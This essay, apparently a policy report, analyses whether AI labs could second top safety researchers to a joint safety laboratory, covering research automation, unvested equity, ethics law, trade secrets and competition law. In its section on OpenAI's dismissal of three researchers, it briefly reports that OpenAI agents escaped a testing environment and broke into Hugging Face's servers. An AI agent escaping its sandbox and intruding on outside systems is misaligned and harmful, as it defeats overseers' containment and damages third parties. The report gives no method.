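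Researchers inside a lab do not get all the computing power they want. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* reports that researchers there must apply to top executives for computing credits to start a project. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, denied that the company was neglecting long-term work and said that foundational research still took up most of its computing power. But when computing power is rationed, some projects will still lose out. A lab loses little by lending an excellent researcher whose project has just been turned down, so its strongest people are not always the hardest to spare.

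A slowdown in the race might free fewer researchers than expected. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Computing power for experiments on models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week, but work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. If managers redeploy researchers as readily as chips, a lab that pauses one project will quickly give its people other work.

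### Whether automation makes top researchers easier to spare

The same spending could eventually make people less necessary. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, completed without help 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks it gave them, up from 23 per cent in March. Over the same months, success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The Rundown AI cautions that researchers also changed what they delegated, so better choices of task may explain some of the improvement.

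Claude models led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. Agents have also done well at safety research. In an experiment described on the Gaugr blog, Anthropic studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers recovered 23 per cent of the gap between the starting performance and the best possible in about a week, while Claude agents recovered 97 per cent with about $18,000 of computing.

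Agents also take over some of the informal help that makes a senior colleague hard to spare. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours. If Ruth's two junior colleagues could ask an agent how her tools work, her manager would have a weaker case for keeping her until the launch.

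Yet people chose the problem in Anthropic's experiment and decided how to score it. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its agents' output, and that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Researchers OpenAI interviewed in the autumn criticised the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, though they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce important insights for Astra's successor. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

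Automating most of a job can make the rest more valuable. Suppose people must do 20 per cent of a project themselves, and agents do the other 80 per cent ten times as fast as before. The project now takes 28 per cent of its former time, and the human part accounts for 71 per cent of that. If only one researcher can do the human part, her absence holds up nearly everything. Something like this has already happened at Anthropic, where human review of code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

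It is less certain that only Ruth can do it. Anthropic studied people using its programming agent, Claude Code, and found that agents do not replace knowledge of the subject, but that experts do only modestly better with them than people of intermediate skill. If frontier research is similar, a good colleague with agents might stand in for a great one. This may not carry over, because most work with Claude Code is much more routine than deciding which safety problem to attack.

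Faster progress also makes a long absence more disruptive. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other labs' models. If the rate has about doubled, a researcher on a two-year secondment would miss as much progress as four years once brought, and have much more to catch up on when she returned.

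Automation has probably made strong programmers and experimenters easier for a lab to spare, and the few people who choose problems and judge results harder to spare. A shared effort would most need the people who choose and judge. That could change within a year or two if agents' judgement improves as quickly as their programming has. In the meantime, a lab might find it easier to contribute agents and computing power, and a shared effort with plenty of both might need only a few outstanding people to direct them.

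### Evidence that would settle it

The most direct evidence about c would come from researchers' past absences. People resign, fall ill and take parental leave, often at times that have little to do with how their projects are going. A lab could compare delays on those projects with delays on similar projects that nobody left, and repeat the comparison for its most senior researchers alone. It could also disclose, without names, how often it matched outside offers and for which kinds of work.

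To find out how automation is changing the value of staff, one would need to know who does the work that agents cannot. OpenAI already sorts its agents' work into six phases, from deciding what to study to communicating the results. Sorting staff hours into the same phases, by seniority, would show whether five researchers or fifty make the decisions. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 per cent of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. It would help to know which staff respondents would have given up, and whether they ever included the team's best researcher.

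Labs have an interest in the answers, so a third party should collect them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends that a third party survey or interview lab employees, managers and leaders about how much AI speeds up their work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. Those evaluators would be well placed to ask about absences too. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further, a finding directly relevant to how much any one person matters. However, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

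Evidence about r would have to come from how rival labs use shared results. A lab would lose little by contributing if rivals mostly used them in safety testing, but its managers would have good reason to keep their best researchers on the lab's own projects if competitors soon used the results to sell their products.

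## Unvested equity and deferred pay

Even when a lab agrees to release a researcher, she may lose millions of dollars by joining the shared effort, because much of her pay comes as shares she has not yet earned.

### From grant to cash

A new researcher receives a grant of restricted stock units, which turn into shares, or of options, which let her buy shares later at a price set on the day of the grant. She earns the grant over time under a vesting schedule. Walker's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* describes the usual start-up schedule as four years with a one-year cliff. None of the grant vests until her first anniversary, when a quarter does, and the rest follows in small instalments.

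*OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that OpenAI shortened its vesting cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and ended it that December, and that xAI made a similar change. The aim, according to Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025), was to let new staff take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested. Removing the cliff makes a lab easier to join, but it does little for a researcher whom a shared body wants in her third year, because she would already be long past it.

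Companies commonly add top-up grants, each with its own schedule. Suppose Ruth gets a new $4 million grant every year, vesting evenly over four years. From the fourth grant on, she has $10 million unvested just after each new grant: $4 million from the newest, then $3 million, $2 million and $1 million from the three before it. This amount stays the same as long as the yearly grants continue, so she can't just wait until all her shares have vested.

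Staff at a private company cannot sell their vested shares on a public market, so they mostly depend on tender offers, organised sales in which investors or the company buy some of their shares. After a stock-market listing, they can sell to anyone, usually once a lock-up (a temporary ban on sales by insiders) has ended. A lock-up gives a researcher no reason to stay, because if she leaves she normally keeps her vested shares and loses only the unvested ones.

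### What the shares were worth in late 2026

OpenAI is still private. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) lists staff share sales of $1.5 billion in 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 at a $500 billion valuation, and about $7 billion in August 2026 at an $852 billion valuation. In November OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). In September it had wanted at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it expected. It has delayed its IPO to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), so its staff will depend on tender offers for a while yet.

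Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). The company was worth $1.6 trillion at the end of its first trading week (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). EconoTimes calculates in *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) that, at the offer price, the shares promised to staff through options and restricted stock units were worth $232.5 billion, an average of about $44 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees.

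That average is misleading. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million, 600 of them more than $100 million, so at least 2,500 held less than $10 million. The total also mixes vested and unvested awards, so it doesn't show what a typical researcher would forfeit by resigning.

Google's parent company and Meta have been listed for years, and their staff can generally sell shares soon after vesting. Offers that employees have reported to the pay-comparison site Levels.fyi suggest that Meta's grants usually vest in equal quarterly parts over four years. Google's have often vested faster at first, with roughly 38, 32, 20 and 10 per cent vesting in successive years. After two years, a researcher with a $12 million grant would have $6 million unvested at Meta but $3.6 million at Google.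 The offers that made headlines in 2025 may have had quite different terms.

### What Ruth would lose by going

In a hypothetical case that ignores top-up grants and tax, Ruth has $12 million of unvested shares that vest evenly over three years, and the joint laboratory wants her for two years.

If she resigns, she forfeits the whole $12 million. If she takes unpaid leave that pauses vesting, she receives nothing for two years and then $4 million a year for three years. She forfeits nothing, but two-thirds of the money arrives after the end of the third year, when she would otherwise have had all of it, and she gets the full amount only if she returns and stays until the end of the fifth year. If her lab seconds her and lets vesting continue, she receives her shares on the original schedule.

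Now let the share price double before she decides. The figures in brackets show the result.

| Ruth's choice | Received by the end of year three | Received in years four and five | Forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resigns | $0 ($0) | $0 ($0) | $12m ($24m) |
| Unpaid leave, vesting paused | $4m ($8m) | $8m ($16m) | $0 ($0) |
| Secondment, vesting continued | $12m ($24m) | $0 ($0) | $0 ($0) |

A doubling is plausible. OpenAI's valuation rose two and a half times in about a year, although some of that was new money from investors rather than a higher price per share. After a doubling, resigning to take the same job at the joint laboratory costs Ruth twice as much. If the laboratory had budgeted $12 million in cash to make up her loss, that would cover only half of it. Compensating twenty researchers like her would cost $480 million instead of $240 million.

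In one respect, these sums overstate what she gives up. She would have to work three more years for the $12 million, and another employer would also pay her for three years' work. But another employer has no reason to match the growth in the grant's value since she received it. If her shares were worth $3 million when the lab promised them, the other $9 million is growth that she can collect only by staying.

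Staff options at Anthropic had an average purchase price of $2.91, according to Cameron, so an employee with 150,000 unvested options stood to gain about $12 million at the listing price. A shared body could offer that employee an excellent salary and still fall far short of the $12 million.

The right to return can also affect tax. American law treats one common type of stock option favourably, but only while the holder is an employee and for three months afterwards. For this purpose, a leave of more than three months counts as the end of employment unless a law or contract guarantees the right to return.

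### A stake in one of the rivals

Letting Ruth's shares keep vesting solves her problem but gives the joint laboratory a conflict of interest. She might be testing models from four labs while $12 million of her own money depended on the success of one. If she reported a serious flaw in her own lab's model and its shares fell by 10 per cent, she would lose $1.2 million, while a flaw in a rival's model might make her richer. Ruth may be scrupulously honest, but her colleagues from the other labs would still have reason to wonder whether her shares had influenced her findings.

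Her conflict of interest is slight if she is building an interpretability tool for all four labs to use, but severe if she is helping to decide whose model is too dangerous to release. A panel with one member from each lab would partly balance their financial stakes, though all the members might lose money if a finding led to regulation of the whole industry.

Resigning would not remove the conflict at once. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff, apart from the founders, could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first trading day and can sell another 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 earnings. A researcher who left for a shared body in December 2026 would therefore still hold most of her Anthropic stock, even if she wanted to sell it. A contract could in principle make her pay independent of any one lab's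 share price, but somebody would have to fund it.

### Posts in the US government

A conflict like Ruth's can be a crime in a US federal agency. Section 208 of title 18 of the United States Code bars executive-branch employees from taking part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that affects their own financial interests, which include unvested shares. A test of one company's model would normally count as a particular matter, and a rule aimed at a handful of frontier labs might too.

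The statute also treats an employee as having the interests of her spouse, her minor children, any outside organisation that employs her, and any organisation with which she has an arrangement about future employment. Even if a researcher on secondment sold all her shares, the statute would still treat her lab's interests as hers because she has a right to return.

She could stay out of any matter that affects her lab, but the agency would then lose much of the help it wanted from her. The agency can also waive the rule if it finds her interest too small to be likely to affect her work, but that finding would be hard to justify for $12 million. Ethics regulations exempt small holdings of listed shares, and the limit has long been $15,000 when the matter involves a specific company. OpenAI's staff cannot use that exemption while their shares are unlisted.

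Section 209 bars anyone but the government from paying or topping up a federal employee's salary for her government work, so a lab could not make up the difference between a researcher's old pay and her government salary. The section lets her stay in a former employer's genuine pension, profit-sharing or stock bonus plan. Ordinary vesting might be allowed under such a plan, but vesting that the lab continued *because* she had taken the government post would look very much like a forbidden supplement.

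A lab could instead pay a researcher before she starts her government job. In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), a case about payments Boeing made to five employees leaving for government jobs, the Supreme Court held that section 209 covers only payments to people already in government service. A lab could rely on that ruling to speed up her vesting before she left, but it would be spending millions of dollars to help her go. Congress has also made exceptions, such as a Defense Department exchange programme in which a company keeps paying the employee it lends, though section 208 still applies to that employee.

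A researcher who has to sell shares to take a federal post can defer the capital gains tax under section 1043 of the tax code. She must ask the Office of Government Ethics for a certificate of divestiture before the sale, then put the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days. She owes no tax on the gain until she sells those investments. On $10 million of shares with a $9 million gain, she could postpone about $2.1 million of federal tax at the top rate. The certificate doesn't help with unvested shares or shares still under a lock-up, because she cannot sell them. Special government employees, who serve for no more than 130 days a year, are not eligible.

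### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI's staff could not be sure of keeping even their vested equity. In May of that year, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, declined to sign and expected to lose equity that made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

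Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company told former employees that it would not do so, released most of them from the promise, and removed the terms from its exit papers. It also said that former staff could join tender offers on the same terms as current staff. A former employee shut out of those offers would own valuable shares that she could hardly sell. 金融界 notes that the August 2026 buyback was open to former staff.

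Under OpenAI's old terms, a researcher who left for a shared body might have had to choose between keeping her vested equity and speaking honestly about how OpenAI handled safety. Under the current terms, she risks only her unvested equity.

### Whether money would keep them

Unvested equity can be decisive only if researchers must give it up to join the shared effort. If they have to resign from their labs, recruiting them will be hard, and harder the less wealth they already have. Another $12 million would multiply the wealth of a researcher with $1 million in savings by thirteen, but would add only 12 per cent to the wealth of one with $100 million.

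Many researchers have already sold some of their shares. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had sold $14 billion worth by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). Early hires are probably the freest to leave, because their first grants have fully vested. Somebody who joined Anthropic two years before it listed would give up more by leaving, since under a standard schedule half of her first grant is still unvested and its value has risen sharply. A shared body might therefore find it easier to recruit a famous veteran than the younger colleague who knows the current training run best.

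Some evidence suggests that lab staff care about more than money. Kokotajlo was prepared to give up most of what he had, but he is one person, and he left because he had lost confidence in the company. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. The question suggests that its managers worry about candidates who are motivated by money, but candidates can give the right answer whether or not it is true. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's staff sold less stock than investors had reportedly offered to buy, perhaps because some expected a better price after the listing. They could have resigned and kept the shares they didn't sell, so their decision to hold them is weak evidence about what keeps them at the lab.

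A researcher who is already wealthy may still stay for her unvested shares if she plans to give the money away, because a charity can use money that would add little to her own comfort. *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg) describes how Anthropic also matches shares that its employees donate, at considerable cost to other shareholders. If Ruth believes that $12 million would pay twenty independent safety researchers $200,000 a year for three years, her wish to support safety research gives her a reason to stay until her shares vest, when it might otherwise have drawn her to the joint laboratory.

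On the day Anthropic listed, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that many would leave. The stock has traded for only two weeks, which is too short a time to tell. A better test will come in 2027, when Anthropic's staff can sell much more of their stock while OpenAI's may still be waiting for a listing. If senior researchers then leave Anthropic at a noticeably higher rate than they leave OpenAI, a lack of ready cash had probably kept some of them from leaving earlier.

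## Trade secrets, confidentiality and competition law

Even if Ruth's lab let her shares keep vesting, she might be unable to discuss much of the knowledge that makes her valuable to the joint laboratory. Her employment contract forbids her to reveal her lab's confidential information, and she would spend two years working with people whose employers would want it.

### What a researcher may take with her

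The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets an American company sue in federal court when someone takes its trade secrets. According to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, the company must show that it had a trade secret, that it took reasonable measures to protect it, and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it by improper means. Improper means include breaking a promise of confidentiality but not discovering the same thing independently.

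Information is a trade secret only if it is valuable because outsiders don't know it and can't readily work it out. The weights and training methods of frontier models comfortably meet this test, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. A researcher's general skill isn't a trade secret, so she can use it wherever she works.

| What Ruth knows | Can she use it at the joint laboratory? |
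|---|---|
| How to design and debug an interpretability experiment | Yes, this is general skill |
| A method her lab has published | Yes, unless a patent covers it |
| The unpublished code for her team's tools | Only with her lab's permission |
| The training recipe: the steps and settings that produced the newest model | Only with her lab's permission |
| The data mix: how much of the training text was code, books or web pages | Only with her lab's permission |
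| That a promising safety technique failed on an unreleased model | Probably only with her lab's permission |
| A hunch that the technique isn't worth trying | Unclear |

The last two rows are the difficult ones. Ruth could save her new colleagues from repeating a failed experiment by telling them about it, but the failure can itself be a trade secret, since a rival that knows about it avoids spending money on the same experiment. Even advising a colleague to drop an idea, without explaining why, may reveal the secret.

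Labs can claim safety research as a trade secret too. When Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, it listed its "proprietary safety tuning protocols" among its trade secrets, alongside source code and data-centre designs.

A lab that shares a secret under a confidentiality agreement normally keeps its legal protection, but careless sharing can destroy it. Labs therefore have legal as well as commercial reasons for secrecy, and they also worry about spies. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a *Financial Times* report that Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other staff cannot enter and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. A researcher on loan from OpenAI would be unlikely to get access more easily.

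### Leaving a lab in California and in Britain

A non-compete clause is a promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving a job. With narrow exceptions, such clauses have been void in California since 1872, and since 2024 the state has treated them as void even if the employee signed elsewhere. A researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic can therefore resign and immediately join an independent safety body. The ban doesn't help researchers who want to keep their jobs, because a lab can still forbid its current staff to work for a competitor.

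In some other states, an employer can get much the same result through the inevitable-disclosure doctrine. It lets a court bar someone from a new job she could not do without using her old employer's secrets, even if she took no documents and means no harm. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld an order keeping a former PepsiCo manager out of a job at Quaker for several months, because he knew PepsiCo's plans for competing drinks.

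California courts reject the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which lets a judge bar someone from a new job because she would inevitably use her former employer's trade secrets there. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a state appeals court reasoned that the doctrine would turn ordinary employment agreements into non-competes. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also stops judges from restricting someone's new job merely because of what she knows.

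This protects researchers who leave, but it gives labs a reason to show visitors less. A Californian lab that lets a rival's researcher see its data mix cannot later stop her from returning to her old job on the ground that she would inevitably use what she saw. It would have to prove that she or her employer actually disclosed or used it, so it is safer for the lab not to show her.

British employers have more control over departing staff. A senior researcher may have to give several months' notice and may spend it on "garden leave", paid to stay at home. Her contract may also contain restrictive covenants, which limit what she can do after the job ends. Courts enforce these only if they go no further than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets.

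In April 2025, *Business Insider* reported that Google DeepMind had six-month non-competes for some UK staff who worked on its Gemini models and year-long ones for some senior researchers. Google replied that it used non-competes selectively. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff were contacting him in despair to ask how to escape their notice periods and non-competes. Later that year, the British government consulted on limiting or banning non-competes.

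Whether a non-compete would apply to a shared safety body depends on its wording and on what the body does. A non-profit that builds interpretability tools doesn't obviously compete with Google. An institute that trained its own frontier models, as the International Center for Future Generations proposes, would look much more like a competitor. DeepMind could waive the clause for anyone it chose. But where the clause applies, a researcher's decision alone would not be enough for the body to hire her directly, and a year out of the field would leave much of her knowledge out of date.

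### Lawsuits between AI companies

So far, American judges have been much harder on people accused of taking files than on the companies that hire them. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied xAI's entire source code to a personal account. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accused him of breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets, computer-data offences and fraud. A judge barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information, and OpenAI withdrew its offer. The FBI searched his home. The lawsuit and the criminal investigation were still under way in June 2026, according to heise online's *AI secrets*.

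xAI's separate suit against OpenAI failed. It alleged that eight staff had left for OpenAI in quick succession and that some had taken secrets with them. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had described what its former employees did before they joined OpenAI, but not what OpenAI itself did. The order that kept Li out of OpenAI had also weakened xAI's case, as Beck Reed Riden notes, because OpenAI could hardly have used his knowledge if he never worked there.

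Lin dismissed an amended version in June and did not let xAI try again. She found that xAI had not shown that Li revealed any secrets in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). She also held that asking a recruit about past projects is routine in hiring and does not amount to encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026). That should reassure a shared body that wants to interview researchers from several labs.

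Recruiting former colleagues can be riskier. The data-analysis company Palantir sued three former employees who had joined Percepta, an AI start-up. The judge found that two of them had probably broken promises not to recruit Palantir staff and that the third had probably broken her duty of confidentiality. He let all three keep working at Percepta (Bloomberg Law, *Palantir Gets Partial Win in Fight With Ex-Workers at AI Startup*, 2026) but barred them from trying to hire Palantir's staff or using its confidential information (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-Palantir AI Workers Blocked From Poaching, Using Secrets*, 2026). A scientist who joined a shared research body and then persuaded former colleagues to follow might break a similar promise, though courts in California are less likely to enforce one.

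A dispute between Apple and OpenAI is closer to the situation of a returning secondee. In July 2026 Apple accused OpenAI and two former Apple employees of taking hardware secrets. OpenAI countersued on 27 November, alleging that Apple obtained confidential information by rehiring someone who had worked at OpenAI for six months, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). Apple denies the counterclaims, and the court has not decided whether either account is true. Every researcher on a two-year secondment would likewise return to their original employer after working elsewhere.

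If a secret leaked this way, its owner would struggle to prove it, because outsiders can rarely tell which ideas went into a finished model. The owner may have to argue from timing. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company won a preliminary order after its expert testified that a rival could not have developed its driving system independently in ten weeks. A lab whose model improved sharply soon after its secondee returned might face the same argument, even if it had done all the work itself.

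### Testing a method on a rival's model

Ruth has built a detector for an internal pattern that accompanies false answers. It catches 95 per cent of the false answers given by her own lab's models. She now wants to know whether it works on a model that another lab trained differently, which is the kind of question a joint laboratory ought to be good at answering.

She can use what she knows about how detectors work, but her lab owns the code and must agree to share it. She also needs activations from the other lab's model. These are the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text. If the model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 numbers for every word fragment, that makes a million numbers per fragment.

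Ruth could work out the approximate size of the rival's model, which is secret, from the shape of that file before she ran her first test. In a conventional design, the number of weights is roughly 12 times the number of layers times the square of the layer's width. Here that comes to 12 × 100 × 10,000², or 120 billion.

The rival could avoid this by running the detector itself and sending her only the score. Suppose the score is 60 per cent. The pattern might not exist in this model, which would be an important finding. The rival's engineer might have read the wrong layer, which Ruth could fix in an afternoon. Or something in the model's training might have altered the pattern, and she would have to ask how the rival trained it to confirm that. She could not tell from the score alone which explanation was right.

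She could instead work at the rival's offices, on its computers and under a confidentiality agreement, and take home only the notes it approved. She could then look for the cause herself, and the rival might worry less if she used one of its older models. This seems the best arrangement for the research, but she would still go home knowing things about a competitor. Her own lab might be nearly as uneasy about that as the rival, because the rival could sue her lab over anything she remembered.

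### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A researcher may worry less about a trade-secret suit than about being fired. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides of a well-known recent case. OpenAI said on 9 October that it had parted ways with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni after an investigation found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the three had disclosed.

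The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was the way he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a security incident in July, in which a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing ground and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to the three researchers' letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

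OpenAI may have good evidence that it cannot publish without revealing the same information again, or the researchers may be right that they did only what their jobs required. Outsiders can't tell without the documents or a more specific account from OpenAI. The two accounts could both be partly true, because someone can have permission to talk to an outside body and still share something the permission did not cover.

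Balesni's work across companies closely resembled what members of a shared safety research effort would do every day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the researchers said in their letter that former colleagues had become afraid to do things that had been "an integral part of working at OpenAI". If so, some of the people best suited to a shared effort may now be the most reluctant to join one.

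The law gives researchers only limited protection. An employer in California can usually dismiss a researcher without proving that she took a trade secret, and someone in Ruth's position would then lose her $12 million of unvested shares. The 2016 Act protects people who confidentially report suspected lawbreaking to a government official or a lawyer. A 2025 California law also protects some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or inside the company. Neither law clearly covers a routine technical conversation with METR or with a colleague from a rival lab.

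Ruth would be wise to ask for written permission that lists the people she may talk to, the subjects she may discuss and the person who clears documents. That person would also need to answer quickly, because a researcher who waits a week for every reply will start to guess what she may share. It would help even more if her lab promised not to punish her for anything it had cleared. None of this would help much if the lab were looking for an excuse to dismiss her.

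### What competition law allows

Labs that work together also have to comply with the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to a qualifying research joint venture. Felstead explains that it also limits damages to the harm caused, whereas a company that loses an ordinary antitrust case pays three times that amount. To get this limit, the members must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing. The government then publishes their names and the venture's aims.

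The Act doesn't cover agreements to restrict output. Four labs could jointly study how to detect deception in their models, but the Act wouldn't protect an agreement to stop training new models until they had succeeded. It also doesn't cover exchanges of information about prices, costs or marketing plans unless the research reasonably requires them. Seconded researchers could discuss why a safety test failed, but should not compare what their employers plan to charge for the model.

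Most of the research a joint laboratory would do looks fairly safe under these rules, but the labs have little official guidance to confirm it. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described arrangements they were unlikely to challenge. Felstead suggests that fear of scrutiny may have led OpenAI and Anthropic to test only public models in their joint exercise. Labs can ask the Justice Department to review a proposal in advance, though this takes more work than following published guidelines.

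### Promises not to hire one another's researchers

A lab that lends Ruth to a joint laboratory gives three rivals two years to recruit her. All four labs could promise not to hire one another's secondees, but that promise is the part of the plan most likely to get them into legal trouble.

The four labs may make up most of the market for Ruth's skills. If none of the other three will hire her, her own lab no longer has to match their offers, and she could lose millions of dollars under an agreement she never signed. Competition law protects workers from this much as it protects customers from price fixing.

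In 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to cold-call one another's staff. The companies settled, and in 2015 a court approved a further settlement in which Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel paid employees $415 million. Some of the companies were working together at the time, but the government objected that the agreements covered far more employees than any joint project required. Since 2016 the Justice Department has treated no-hire agreements that serve no legitimate joint purpose as possible crimes.

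A narrower promise not to recruit each other's staff might be lawful. In *Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare* (2021), a federal appeals court applied the rule of reason to a promise not to recruit a business partner's staff, because the promise was reasonably necessary to the two firms' collaboration in supplying nurses. The labs could argue that they wouldn't lend their best people without similar protection. Their case would be strongest if the promise covered only named secondees, lasted only as long as the secondment, and barred the labs from approaching secondees but not from hiring those who applied on their own initiative.

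That would leave a fairly weak promise, since Ruth could apply to a rival the day after having lunch with its head of research. A rule like SEMATECH's, against hiring assignees without their employers' consent, would need the same care, because competitors would jointly control the organization refusing to hire. A lab could more safely rely on its own incentives, such as continued vesting and a good job to return to. It shouldn't agree with the other labs on how generous to make them, because an agreement to limit pay would be at least as risky as one not to hire.

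### The usual safeguards and their cost

Members of MCC, an American computer research consortium founded in the 1980s, had similar fears about revealing secrets to competitors. Companies that do research with competitors have standard safeguards for their secrets. Each safeguard makes it easier for a lab to agree to lend a researcher, but usually makes her less useful to the shared effort or to her own lab.

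One safeguard is to separate teams, so that people who see a rival's confidential information don't work on competing products. At the joint laboratory, this might mean that only three researchers could see a given lab's activations, while the rest saw finished results. It might also mean that Ruth couldn't work on her own lab's next model for six months after she returned. Her manager would then lose her for two and a half years instead of two. A less important colleague would be much easier to spare, and the lab would have a respectable reason for sending him instead.

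A prior-knowledge schedule lists what each participant already knew when the project began. If a researcher's home lab later used a method that also appeared in a rival's files, her schedule could prove that she knew the method before she joined. The list must be detailed to be useful as evidence, but a detailed list would reveal what her lab wants to hide from the others. An independent lawyer could keep it sealed unless a dispute arose. That solves most of the problem for code and finished results, but a researcher's half-formed ideas are hard to list, and they may be what the joint laboratory most wants from her.

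Publication review gives each member lab time to check a paper for the lab's secrets before the paper appears. If four labs each get 30 days, a paper waits 30 days when they review it at the same time and 120 days when they take turns. If each lab objects to one paper in ten, independently of the others, about a third of all papers will meet at least one objection. A fair rule would let a lab remove its own confidential details but not an embarrassing finding. The two can be hard to separate, for example when the evidence that a model is unsafe is how the lab trained it. A researcher who cares about publishing may well decide she has more freedom at her current lab.

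Some technology contracts also include a residuals clause, which lets people use whatever they can remember without the help of documents. The clause would be a great relief to Ruth, who could return to her old job without wondering whether each new idea had come from a rival. The other labs would have more reason to hesitate, because an able researcher would understand more of what she saw and remember far more of it than a mediocre one. They might refuse the clause for Ruth even if they agreed to it for a junior engineer.

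## What safety researchers want from their work

Even if Ruth's lab agrees to lend her, lets her shares keep vesting and gives her written permission to discuss her work, she might say no. Economists have studied how much pay scientists will give up for more freedom in their research, but the evidence on AI safety researchers is mostly interviews, resignation statements and news about who moved where.

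### What scientists will pay to publish

In 2004 the economist Scott Stern published a study of postdoctoral biologists who had each received several job offers. He compared the offers each person received because comparing different scientists would be misleading, as the ablest tend to get offers with both more money and more freedom. Employers that allowed publication offered the same scientist roughly a fifth to a quarter less pay.

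Suppose Ruth earns $500,000 in salary and $4 million in vesting shares each year. If she too would give up a quarter of her pay for the freedom to publish, a shared body would still have to offer her about $3.4 million a year. She may not be willing to give up that large a share, since a quarter of a biologist's salary is much less than the $1.1 million she would lose.

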